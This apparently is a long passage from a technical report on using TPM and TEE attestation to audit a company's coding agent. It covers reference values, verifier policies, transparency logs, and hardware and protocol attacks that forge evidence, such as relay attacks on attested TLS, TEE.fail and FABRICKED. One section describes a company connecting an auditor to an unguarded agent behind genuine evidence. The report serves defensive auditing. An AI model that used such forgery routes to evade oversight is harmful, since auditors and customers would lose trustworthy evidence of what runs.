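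The prototype ephemeral vTPM was faster than a vTPM on the host, so speed is not a reason to avoid this design. Reading PCRs and signing a quote each took about a fifth as long, and extending a PCR took a little over half as long. A physical TPM took 262 milliseconds to sign a quote and 9 milliseconds to extend a PCR, and the paper reports that the ephemeral vTPM was thousands of times faster at both.

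The drawbacks arise because the vTPM keeps no state between boots. The customer has to deliver disk-encryption keys again after each restart, and the paper describes a way to do this once the VM has passed attestation. An auditor loses the reset count, so a new endorsement key shows that the machine has restarted, but not how many times. The design also depends on unpredictable random numbers, because anyone who could guess the vTPM's seeds could forge its quotes. AMD processors have had a bug that made one random-number instruction return a constant, and the paper suggests mixing in a second source of randomness.

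*Unifying Confidential Attestation*, a 2022 KVM Forum talk, presented the idea earlier and noted that only SEV-SNP had the necessary privilege levels. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) similarly objects that the method does not work well on AMD's older SEV machines, which it describes as still in wide use.

Suzaki found that at least one provider, Sakura, now offers an ephemeral TPM. The operating system there runs at VMPL2, and AMD's report covers the vTPM. Keys that Suzaki stored in Sakura's vTPM disappeared after a restart, while those on AWS, Azure and Google survived. But Sakura's confidential VMs did not allow secure boot, so an auditor there has to rely on measurements alone.

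### Combining a TPM with a TEE

*CCxTrust* (2024) uses both a processor's TEE and a TPM instead of deriving one from the other. Each takes its own measurements, and a joint protocol reports them together. Only the TPM stores secrets. The paper describes the TEE's root of trust as a black box inside the processor and the TPM's as a more flexible white box. Its designers also built a confidential TPM for use inside protected virtual machines.

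The combined attestation was 24% more efficient in their tests, while the confidential TPM performed 16.47% worse than a standard TPM. That slowdown would matter little to an auditor who requests a quote every few minutes. The larger operational drawback is that the verifier needs certificates and reference values for two systems. However, a forger who has broken only one system still has to get past the other. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also combines the two, but to show where a confidential VM is running.

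### Flaws in shared TPM code

Many TPMs, physical and virtual, use code from the Trusted Computing Group's reference implementation, so one mistake in that code can affect both. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (August 2026) disclosed two flaws that could let someone with privileged access to a TPM obtain forged attestations. AMD and Intel were affected, and the notice had no statement from AWS, Google or Microsoft about their clouds. The maintainer of libtpms, a separate software TPM, reported that normal builds were safe.

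A flaw undermines the enrolment challenge used to prove that an attestation key is inside the TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) explains that a TPM could accept an outside key as its own when it holds only the public half. The company could then enrol a key whose private half it kept elsewhere, and sign any quote it liked. The guidance gives a different enrolment method that resists this even on an unpatched TPM.

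The other flaw is that the time a TPM takes to decrypt with an RSA key reveals roughly one bit for each operation an attacker observes. A strict deadline limits the leak. If each operation takes 100 milliseconds, an attacker with 100 seconds can recover fewer than half the bits of a 2,048-bit message. Elliptic-curve keys avoid the problem altogether.

The 2023 ephemeral vTPM uses Microsoft's reference implementation and the usual enrolment challenge, so it may have inherited both flaws. A verifier that takes Azure's attestation key directly from the runtime claims does not use that challenge, so an attacker cannot exploit it to enrol a false key.

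### Who filled in the report data?

A vTPM and IMA alone do not stop an administrator on Host B from using a script to put the wrong key's hash in a genuine report, because the verifier still cannot tell which program filled in the report data.

Ishikura, Chikara and colleagues addressed this problem in June 2026 at the First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT (HAP '26). In their design, a component inside the VM's kernel acts as a small certificate authority and certifies the key of the program that prepares the report. That program bundles the verifier's nonce, the boot parameters, the PCR values, the IMA log, the public keys and the certifications, and puts the bundle's hash in the report data. The verifier receives the bundle, recalculates the hash and checks who certified the reporting program. The administrator's script would not have this certification.

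This works only if the kernel is trustworthy, because a modified kernel could certify the script. On an SEV-SNP machine whose launch measurement stops at the virtual firmware, the auditor would also need measured direct boot or a protected vTPM to establish which kernel issued the certificate.

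## How does a verifier know that a measurement is a good one?

After confirming that evidence is genuine, a verifier compares the recorded hashes with its list of reference values. If the list includes the hash of a kernel with a security hole, every machine running that kernel will pass. The signature on the evidence shows only that a hash was recorded, so an auditor also has to check where the list came from.

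In an essay published on Unmitigated Risk, Hurst points out that nobody has built a shared database of TPM measurements, although TPMs have existed for twenty years. Such databases exist for malware samples and web certificates, and anyone can search them.

### Why a TPM host has so many valid values

Hurst's example is a fleet of servers of one hardware model. The servers run 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial RAM disks, in any combination:

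**3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of PCR values**

Five hardware models bring the total to 360 combinations, and variations in the kernel command line multiply it again. Updates also add many combinations at once. A fifth kernel, which is only one new file, would raise the total from 360 to 450.

A verifier can easily store 360 values, but finding out what they should be is hard. It could calculate them if it knew the hash of every measured item and the order of the measurements. On a physical server, it often knows neither.

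The order can change between two boots of the same machine, because drivers and devices do not always start in the same sequence. If three drivers can start in any order, PCR 2 can end up with any of six values, which turns 72 combinations into 432. According to the Trusted Computing Group's specification, which Hurst quotes, "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value" for operating-system boot code.

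It can also be unclear what was measured. A log entry for a piece of firmware often gives only a memory address and a size. Intel requires a confidentiality agreement before it discloses how Boot Guard takes its measurements, and Dell adds configuration data to PCR 6 in an undocumented format.

Firmware makers could solve this by publishing the values, but most don't. The IETF's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* calls for software suppliers to provide signed reference values, but it is voluntary guidance for makers of equipment such as routers and firewalls.

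Most operators therefore record the values of a machine they believe to be good. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* explains how to generate a policy from a server's current boot log, and warns that the policy is very strict because any kernel or system update changes the boot. In a GitHub issue, the developer deeglaze complains that signed PCR values often come from a "boot, snapshot, ship it" routine in which nobody has vetted the individual events.

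This is a bigger problem for an auditor than for the company. If the company takes its snapshot from a server with a modified kernel, that kernel's measurement becomes the reference value, and every later match shows only that nothing has changed since the snapshot. The auditor should at least watch the company set up a clean machine from the vendors' files and take the snapshot from that.

### Four checking policies

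Hurst describes four policies and ranks them from the strongest and most demanding to the weakest and least demanding. They differ in how they would treat a server that starts an old, vulnerable kernel with a valid vendor signature.

| Policy | What the verifier checks | What an auditor can conclude | Does the old kernel pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | PCR values against a fixed list | The machine started one of the listed combinations | Only if the list includes it |
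| Event-log rules | Each entry in the replayed log against a set of rules | The boot obeyed the rules | Yes, unless a rule restricts kernel hashes or versions |
| Signed baseline | PCR values against values signed with a trusted key | The key's holder approved this boot | Only if the holder signed a baseline that includes it |
| Device identity only | The TPM's endorsement key | The evidence comes from a known TPM | Yes |

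With event-log rules, the verifier needs a reference value for each component instead of each combination. Suppose the five hardware models each have their own 3 firmware versions but share everything else. The verifier then needs 15 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24 hashes instead of 360, and a new kernel adds one. The rules can also ignore the order in which drivers start. Attestation services from Intel, Google and Microsoft all check properties of the log rather than exact PCR values.

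However, a verifier using this policy checks only what the rules cover. A sample policy in Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* tests whether secure boot is on and whether the kernel command line is well formed. Its example of the command-line test accepts any text that contains "/grub", so that test alone would miss an added option like the one in AWS's PCR12 advisory. An Intel sample policy for TDX machines also requires secure boot and checks the TDX measurement. An auditor should read the rules before relying on a "pass".

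Signed baselines make updates easier for the company because a TPM can tie a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, to the key that signs baselines instead of to particular PCR values. After an update, the security team signs a new baseline and the server can still decrypt its disk. But if the company's team holds the signing key, the auditor learns from a match only that the company approved its own software. The auditor would need to hold the signing key or also sign each baseline.

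Hurst's ranking assumes that the reference values are correct. When the company under audit supplies them, an exact match may be weaker evidence than passing a few event-log rules that the auditor wrote using hashes from the software vendors.

Strict policies can also reject good machines. The Trusted Computing Group notes that in a large AI cluster, one false attestation failure could lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions. Operators therefore have a reason to loosen a rule that machines keep failing, so an auditor should ask for the policy's history as well as its current version.

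The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft on designing attestation systems, explains that if two verifiers receive the same inputs and make no errors, they can disagree only because their policies differ. For such cases, the draft suggests that verifiers could keep an audit trail for outsiders to inspect.

Such a trail should include measurements that matched no reference value. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) gives the example of a plug-in storage device that the reference-value supplier did not anticipate. Under Part 2, an unmatched measurement is still a valid statement about the machine, and the party relying on the result decides whether it matters. An auditor of Host A would want the trail to list that storage device, even if the company's policy ignores it.

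### Why exact match suits an enclave

An AWS Nitro Enclave has one image, and the same image always produces the same measurements. The main values don't include undocumented firmware settings or drivers from add-in cards. If the company releases a new version of its agent every week, the auditor needs 52 sets of values a year, however many servers run it.

Some of an enclave's values vary between servers. Trusted Computing Group guidance distinguishes claims about a class of identical components from claims about one instance. Nitro's PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 describe the image, so a verifier can use one reference value for each across the whole fleet. PCR4 depends on the parent server's ID, so a verifier can use it to tell servers apart but can't match it against a single value for the fleet.

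Exact matching works even better if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor can then build the image, calculate the PCRs and compare them with those in the attestation document, without taking a reference value from the company.

A confidential VM that runs a general-purpose operating system is closer to Host A. According to deeglaze, the measurements on TDX machines include hardware description tables, the layout of processors and memory, secure boot variables and GRUB commands. These vary across a large fleet, as they do on physical servers. The suggested solution is the same as for those servers, which is to use the run-time registers only to protect the event log and have the verifier check the entries against its policy.

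SEV-SNP's launch measurement comes without a log, so the verifier needs a complete list of valid values. With measured direct boot, 3 virtual firmware versions, 4 kernels and 3 initial RAM disks give 36 possible measurements, and offering the VM with 3 virtual processor counts raises this to 108. The verifier can calculate all 108 values if it has the components. Calculating the valid values is often impossible for a physical server with undocumented firmware events.

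If the launch measurement covers only the firmware and the auditor relies on a vTPM for the kernel, the auditor faces the same difficulties as with PCR values. The company can avoid most of them by building the VM like an enclave, with one fixed image that contains only what the agent needs.

Trusted Computing Group guidance treats a confidential VM as two attesters, the hosting platform and the software inside the VM, and allows a different verifier for each. This suits an audit of Host B because the cloud provider and the processor's maker can supply reference values for the platform, while the auditor concentrates on the values for the company's image.

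### Signed reference manifests

A reference manifest is a signed file in which a supplier lists the measurements to expect from its product. NSA's *TCG PC Client RIM* describes the Trusted Computing Group's format for PCs. A base file identifies the product and contains hashes of supporting files. Those supporting files can hold an expected event log or a list of PCR values. The bundle can also include manifests from the makers of individual components.

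The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* limits this format to measurements taken during boot. On Host A, reference values for the agent's own files would have to come from another source.

The IETF's format, CoRIM, is more general. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) explains that the supplier that knows a component best should ideally provide its values, and that a verifier combines the manifests. A CoRIM can list undesired values as well as desired ones, so a supplier could use it to identify a bootloader with a known vulnerability. It can also set a minimum security version instead of an exact value. If a processor maker accepted version 8 or later of its security firmware, an update to version 9 would need no new manifest.

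A server contains parts from many suppliers. Trusted Computing Group guidance describes how the server's maker can copy the suppliers' values into one manifest that only the maker signs. The verifier then needs only the maker's key, but it has to trust that the maker copied the values correctly. The maker may also have to issue a new manifest whenever a supplier updates a part.

A new manifest does not necessarily cancel the old one, because other customers may still run the older version. Host A could run firmware with a vulnerability that its maker fixed a year ago and still match a genuine, signed manifest. The maker could revoke that one manifest by its identifier. Revoking the signing certificate would also work, but would invalidate every other manifest signed with the same key. An auditor should check for revocations and, where possible, set a minimum version.

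Work on the formats advanced in 2026:

- In January, the Trusted Computing Group published requirements for the certificates and manifests that suppliers of business PCs and servers should provide. The specification they replace covered only PCs.
- In June, Deshpande and Fossati (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements*, adapted CoRIM to Arm's confidential-computing hardware.
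- In July, the Trusted Computing Group closed its public review of Part 2 of the attestation framework. Part 1 had been final since November 2025.
- In August, the group published rules for writing component manifests in CoRIM.
- In November, the IETF working group released the twelfth revision of CoRIM, which was still a draft.

Adoption is further behind. Michael Richardson, who shepherds Birkholz and colleagues' draft through the IETF, wrote in August 2025 that nearly all the people implementing CoRIM were its authors, and that the specification was complex and would benefit from another implementation. In April 2026, Hurst still found no firmware or operating-system vendors publishing reference values at large scale. The new documents give suppliers a format for these values, but Part 2 of the framework describes design patterns and doesn't require anyone to publish. A company buying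 servers could require manifests in its purchase contract, and an auditor could recommend this.

### Reproducible builds

Even with a signed manifest, the verifier has to trust the supplier that a hash belongs to the software it describes. Reproducible builds let others check this by building the software from source and comparing the hashes. Ordinary build tools often insert the current time or process files in an unpredictable order, so two builds of the same source have different hashes. Developers have to remove these differences before an outsider can reproduce the measured file.

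*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of openness for software in systems such as TEEs. The levels are meant to make false security claims easier to discover.

| Level | What is available | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The compiled program | Hash it and compare the result with the measurement |
| 2 | A compiled program that outsiders can run | Test its behaviour as well |
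| 3 | The source code | Read it, but not confirm that the measured program came from it |
| 4 | Source code with a reproducible build | Read it and connect it to the measurement |
| 5 | A formal proof of security properties | Check the proof |

For attestation, the biggest improvement comes at level 4, because the auditor can connect the code they read to the hash in the evidence. The provider assigns its own levels and an outside evaluator confirms them. A system's overall level is the lowest level among its claims, so a provider can't use several open components to obscure a closed one.

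The levels assume public release, which a company selling a coding agent may refuse. It could instead give the auditor confidential access to the source and the build instructions. The auditor could then reproduce the container image and compute its hash independently, although customers would have to rely on the auditor's report.

### Transparency logs

A company could show its auditor one build and give some customers another. If it also controlled the reference values, it could add the second build's hash without telling anyone. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list that supports new entries but exposes any attempt to change or remove old ones:

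1. The company adds the signed hash of each build to the log.
2. The log's operator returns a proof that the entry is there.
3. The verifier accepts a measurement only if it has such a proof.
4. Auditors, customers and other observers watch the log for unexpected entries.

The company must now either log the second build, where others can see it, or fail verification. If it has announced 13 releases and the log contains 14 entries, the auditor can ask about the extra one. The log is useless if the verifier skips step 3, because the company can then run a build it never logged.

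Google already publishes a log for its Pixel phones' factory images, and the Go programming language uses one for software packages. Hurst, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, says server firmware makers are the missing participants.

A build can be logged without anyone having examined it. To make examination practical, the Trusted Computing Group suggests either publishing the compiled programs so that anyone can inspect them or paying for one trusted audit that all of a vendor's customers can use. Only the audit is likely to suit a company with a private agent. The auditor could sign a report giving the hash of the build it reviewed, and the group's guidance allows a verifier to pass along information about the software's origin with its result. A customer could then tell whether the auditor had reviewed a build or the company had only logged it.

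## Who can still produce false evidence, and at what cost?

Someone who can falsify the evidence can mislead an auditor even when the reference values are good. Their access to the machine determines what they can falsify. A company that owns its servers has several kinds of access, while on a rented server the company and the cloud provider each have some of them.

| Adversary | Does TPM evidence hold? | Does TEE evidence hold? |
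|---|---|---|
| Attacker on the network | Yes, on a patched TPM | Yes, but the connection may lead to another machine |
| Company administrator | Partly: can add false measurements but not remove true ones | Partly: the launch measurement holds, but report data may be false |
| Host operator, using software only | Not if another machine answers, or if the operator runs the vTPM | Yes, on patched machines |
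| Person with physical access | Not if the TPM's link to the processor is exposed | No on Intel; on AMD, the VM's own keys can leak |
| Hardware vendor | No | No |

### An attacker on the network

An outsider with no account on a server can still send it requests and time the replies. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that needed no physical access. It used small differences in signing time to recover private keys from Intel's firmware TPM, which has no dedicated chip, and from an STMicroelectronics TPM chip. Both makers released fixes, but a key stolen before an update can still sign false quotes afterwards, and the thief can write any firmware version in them. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company has enrolled a new attestation key since the update.

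TEE evidence has a newer problem in the connection that carries the report. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic. In attested TLS, the server also sends attestation evidence so that the client knows the encrypted connection ends inside a TEE. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes two ways this can go wrong.

In a diversion attack, two genuine TEEs run identical software on different machines, and the attacker redirects the client to the wrong one. The measurements match, so the client does not detect the switch. Sardar found this weakness in Intel's version of attested TLS and in a draft IETF standard. It would matter to an auditor if the other machine were in the company's own laboratory, where someone could tamper with its memory.

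In a relay attack, the client's connection can end at a machine without a TEE. The attacker passes on evidence from a genuine TEE, and the client then encrypts its data for the attacker. In *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption. Using ProVerif, a tool that searches protocols for attacks, they found that none prevented relays. The server produces its evidence before the key that will encrypt the data exists, so the evidence can't refer to that key.

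According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, a public record of the flaw in the product Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key. This could take physical access or a side channel, such as timing that leaks information about the key. Someone who can only intercept traffic therefore can't carry out the attack. The flaw's severity rating is 7.5 out of 10.

Sardar and colleagues first informed a vendor in October 2025. By late November 2026, they reported the following responses:

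- Cocos AI and another developer, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had archived its sample implementation.
- The authors of the draft IETF standard had withdrawn it.
- Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing remained vulnerable.

This is the researchers' own account, in an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names both products as affected and describes Private Processing as a system for WhatsApp. According to Sardar, the firm Trail of Bits did an extensive security review of Meta's system and did not find the relay attacks.

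Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken, because the flaw is in a protocol and the hardware still works as intended. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative that checks each TEE first, gives a secret only to those that pass, and uses that secret to set up the connection. Sardar instead favours attestation after the handshake, when the encryption key exists, although formal analysis of that proposal was still under way. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying the evidence to key material that the server creates for the current connection.

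A TPM quote doesn't avoid the problem, because its nonce doesn't show that the connection ends at the machine containing the TPM.

### An administrator at the company

The company under audit may have no trouble meeting the precondition for a relay attack. If Host B's software lets administrators read the agent's memory or key files, one of them can copy the temporary key. The company could then connect the auditor to an agent without guardrails while presenting the approved agent's evidence. Sardar (2026) made a similar point in slides for a July IETF meeting, which depict a genuine AI agent and an impostor. According to the slides, there is no protection if anyone other than the agent has the key, for instance because someone supplied it while the agent was running.

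Sakurai argues that, with well-designed attested TLS, the key can leak only through a physical attack, so a machine in a guarded data centre is safe from relays. He explicitly sets aside bugs in the workload, and his argument doesn't suit an audit in which the workload's developers are under suspicion. Van Lare's design doesn't suit such an audit either, because an administrator who can read the shared secret can give it to another machine. In both cases, the auditor needs a measured image that keeps administrators out.

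This adversary needs only root access, which the company already has. Someone with root access can also add false values to a TPM's registers and supply false report data, but can't change existing measurements.

### The operator of the host

The company operates Host A, so it can have a clean server answer the verifier's challenges at no cost beyond that second server. *Proof of Cloud* describes a subtler version, in which the operator runs a confidential VM on one machine and forwards only its TPM requests to an honest machine elsewhere. Both signatures are genuine. The verifier would catch a careless operator because the TPM's registers wouldn't match the VM's, but it might miss the attack if the operator started the same software on both machines.

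On Host B, the cloud provider is the operator, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand attacks by the operator. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an operator who controlled the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware could forge attestation reports and run a customer's VM in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it. The attack used only software, so it needed no equipment and no visit to the data centre.

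AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and that firmware as untrusted, so the flaw broke a guarantee that SEV-SNP is meant to provide. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes from late November and December for its main server processors. It rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and gives the minimum version that a verifier should require.

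| AMD EPYC series | Minimum SNP firmware version |
|---|---|
| 7003 | 29, with mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
| 9005 | 5 |

A verifier that accepts older firmware versions can't rule out a forged report. Requiring a minimum firmware version should work even against a dishonest operator, because a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to derive the signing key of an updated one.

The host can also interfere with a VM without forging evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML. The host gives each VM tables that describe the VM's hardware, and these tables can contain code that the VM's kernel runs. Malicious code in them can read and change the VM's protected memory. According to the essay, Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an SEV-SNP server.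 TDX firmware can measure the tables into RTMR0, but Google publishes no signed reference values that a verifier could compare with that measurement.

### A person who can touch the server

A separate TPM chip receives its measurements over wires on the mainboard. *Proof of Cloud* lists interception of this link among the threats to a bare-metal server, which a customer rents whole. Because a TPM accepts measurements from any sender, a device on the link could supply the hashes of an approved boot while the processor ran something else. The TPM standard allows encrypted exchanges, which can hide secrets from an eavesdropper but don't stop the device from sending false measurements.

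A firmware TPM has no exposed link of this kind. If Host A has a separate chip, the risk remains, because the company owns the building and can open the case. A platform certificate describes how the manufacturer assembled the machine but doesn't rule out later changes.

Physical attacks on TEEs became much cheaper in 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and observes the encrypted data passing through. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment. Intel and AMD server processors produce the same encrypted result whenever they write the same data to the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

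Researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys, which let them sign SGX and TDX reports for software running without any protection. Intel's checks rated the machine fully up to date, so requiring the latest version would not have exposed the forgeries. According to an essay by an engineer at Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged TDX quote passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

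The false CPU report also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, because nothing trustworthy then connected the GPU's evidence to the machine doing the work. Without needing to compromise the GPU, Chuang and colleagues presented evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran the interface to a language model with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check.

On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside an SEV-SNP machine but did not report forging AMD's attestation signature. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, whereas AMD's Secure Processor signs SEV-SNP reports itself. This gives an auditor only limited assurance, because anyone who steals the key named in Host B's report data can pose as Host B with a genuine report.

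Neither vendor offered a quick fix. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack, which might let an intruder run code on the Secure Processor. AMD also considered this attack out of scope but still issued fixes in December 2025, perhaps because firmware could fix the problem.

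A further attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It uses a small, cheap interposer that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Earlier interposers for this type of memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed it down. The new one runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

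| Attack | Access and cost | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | Forged SGX reports |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Forged SGX and TDX reports; stolen keys from inside an AMD VM |
| FABRICKED, April 2026 | Control of the host's software, no equipment | Forged AMD reports, until AMD's fixes |
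| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server, low cost | Forged TDX reports; interference with AMD VMs |

A lasting fix requires new memory-encryption hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for in 2026. Intel is changing its product range for other reasons, and *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company will concentrate on TDX. TDX currently relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes, so Intel will presumably need another way to sign them.

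For now, the protection against these attacks is the data centre's guards and locks. They are a reasonable safeguard for Host B, because the company under audit can't enter the provider's building. If the company instead ran confidential VMs on its own servers, it would be both tenant and host operator and would have physical access to the hardware, so a TDX report from those servers would be weak evidence in an audit of the company.

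### The hardware vendor

A TPM maker could certify a signing key that isn't inside any TPM, and a processor maker could certify a key for signing false reports. A verifier would accept either key. Sakurai notes that a TEE's vendor knows the signing key or the secret behind it, and that AMD manages the secrets it uses to derive cloud providers' signing keys.

Legal compulsion is the most plausible way to produce false evidence. Ritual's engineer argues in the essay that a government could order a processor maker to disclose its keys and a cloud provider to cooperate, and notes that in 2023 US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The engineer calls the part about processor keys speculative, and the number of letters doesn't show that any government has issued such an order.

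A company that sells a coding agent can't produce false evidence this way, so most auditors can accept the risk. The risk matters if the company under audit also makes the security hardware, or if the suspect is a government. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 appraisal of attestation designs by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, suggests research into chips that generate their root keys from tiny physical variations, which would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer.

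### Proving where a confidential VM runs

Because of the physical attacks, a machine's security depends partly on where it is. A TDX quote identifies the processor and the software but not the building. The essay by Ritual's engineer gives the example of Google's virtual firmware, which anyone can download and run in a basement. The resulting evidence looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre.

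*Proof of Cloud* proposes a solution called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It adds TPM evidence to show that a confidential VM is running in a known provider's data centre. The design trusts the provider to guard its buildings and to certify its TPMs honestly, but it doesn't trust the host's software with secrets. On an ordinary rented VM, it works like this:

1. The verifier sends the VM a nonce.
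2. The VM obtains a TDX quote and a vTPM quote.
3. The verifier checks that the certificate for the vTPM comes from the provider.
4. The verifier, or software inside the VM, compares the registers in the two quotes. For example, PCRs 1 and 7 should describe the same startup steps as RTMR0.

On a bare-metal server, the customer installs the hypervisor, so the design has to check it too. The processor uses a dynamic launch to measure the hypervisor and the vTPM into the physical TPM. The vTPM's signing key works only if those measurements are correct, and the confidential VM puts a hash of that key in its report data. This links the VM to a physical TPM that the provider has certified.

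The designers tested DCEA on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which has no run-time registers to compare with the PCRs, so an auditor couldn't use it on an SEV-SNP version of Host B. According to Sakurai, the TPM steps take about 550 milliseconds with a physical TPM and 300 with a vTPM, which is fast enough for an occasional audit.

The designers also prove mathematically that DCEA resists relays, assuming that nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail undermines that assumption. An attacker with a key from a TDX machine in a basement could forge a quote whose registers and key hash match a TPM quote from a genuine cloud server. The verifier should therefore also check which processor the signing key belongs to.

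Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) do this more directly. The owner of a data centre signs a list of its machines' identifiers, and the verifier checks that the identifier accompanying a TDX quote is on the list. Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel machines. An attacker who steals a key from a machine outside the data centre can't use it to pass either check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier, which isn't on the list.

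Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who also helped design DCEA, conclude that neither DCEA nor POE is sufficient alone. POE is simpler but provides no evidence about the hypervisor. DCEA can provide that evidence on bare-metal servers but is harder to integrate. They add that POE may be enough for a conventional cloud, where contracts bind the parties.

Both approaches also depend on the provider keeping an accurate inventory. Suppose a provider endorses a server until December but sells it to the company in June. Unless the provider withdraws the endorsement, the server will still pass as a machine in the data centre, even though the company can now open it. An auditor should ask how long endorsements last and how quickly the provider revokes them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, but adding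 a machine requires a majority vote and costly checks, such as a visit by a witness.

### Do two roots of trust fail independently?

DCEA relies on a processor maker and a cloud provider, while the combined design in *CCxTrust* relies on a TEE and a TPM. Requiring both kinds of evidence is most valuable if whatever defeats one does not also defeat the other.

Suppose a forger has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating the TPM and the same chance of defeating the trusted execution environment. If the failures are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 200 chance that the forger gains physical access to the server, and that access defeats both, the overall chance is at least 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher. These figures are invented, but they show why an auditor should look for shared causes of failure before relying on the number of signatures.

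| Source of TPM evidence | What could defeat it together with the TEE |
|---|---|
| Separate TPM chip | Physical access to the server |
| Firmware TPM | A flaw in a security processor that also supports the TEE |
| vTPM run by the cloud provider | A dishonest provider with access to the hardware |
| vTPM inside the confidential VM | A forged TEE report |

AMD's firmware TPM runs on the same Secure Processor that signs SEV-SNP reports. The physical attack that AMD fixed in December 2025 could therefore have affected both, although AMD's notice mentions only SEV-SNP. A vTPM inside a confidential VM, as on Azure, is even less independent of the TEE, because anyone who can forge its report can also supply a false vTPM.

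Sakurai objects that adding a TPM brings weaknesses such as TPM-Fail into a system that might not need a TPM. This is a fair criticism of DCEA's location claim, which fails if the TPM evidence is false. But *Proof of Cloud* points out that the TEE's own guarantees remain, so a verifier that still requires a valid TEE report is no worse off than without the TPM.

For Host B, the provider's evidence is a useful second check because the company doesn't control it. If the company stole an Intel signing key from a server in its laboratory, it still wouldn't have the cloud provider's certificate or endorsement for that server. On Host A, the company can reach both the TPM's wiring and the processor's memory, so if a TEE were added there, its signature and the TPM's would be much less independent than they might appear to the auditor.

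## How far does either kind of evidence reach into the agent, its model and its actions?

A verifier with genuine evidence and good reference values can identify software that a machine loaded. But the coding agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company adds to every request), the guardrail file, the tools the agent can call, and the code and documents it reads. The program, weights, prompt and guardrails may stay the same for weeks, so an auditor can approve their hashes in advance. A customer's instructions and the agent's replies are new each time, so nobody can have a reference value for them.

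### What MITRE's controls measure

MITRE's May 2026 draft framework, by Spina and colleagues, contains seven controls for AI systems. Four concern what the machine loads, and three concern what happens while it runs.

| Control | What the verifier checks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An integrity check built into their encryption | Which model the holder of the key encrypted |
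| Model's origin | The publisher's signature over a list of the model's files | Whether this is the current version |
| Guardrails and system prompt | Hashes of their files, which IMA takes as they load | Whether the agent obeys them |
| Sources of retrieved data | A signed list of permitted databases and document hashes | Whether a permitted source contains malicious text |
| Connections to those sources | The agent's network connections, compared with the list | What passes over a permitted connection |
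| Behaviour of the model's process | System calls and connections, compared with an expected profile | Misbehaviour that fits the profile |
| Drift in the model's outputs | Warnings from a separate monitoring service | The format of this evidence, which the draft leaves to a later version |

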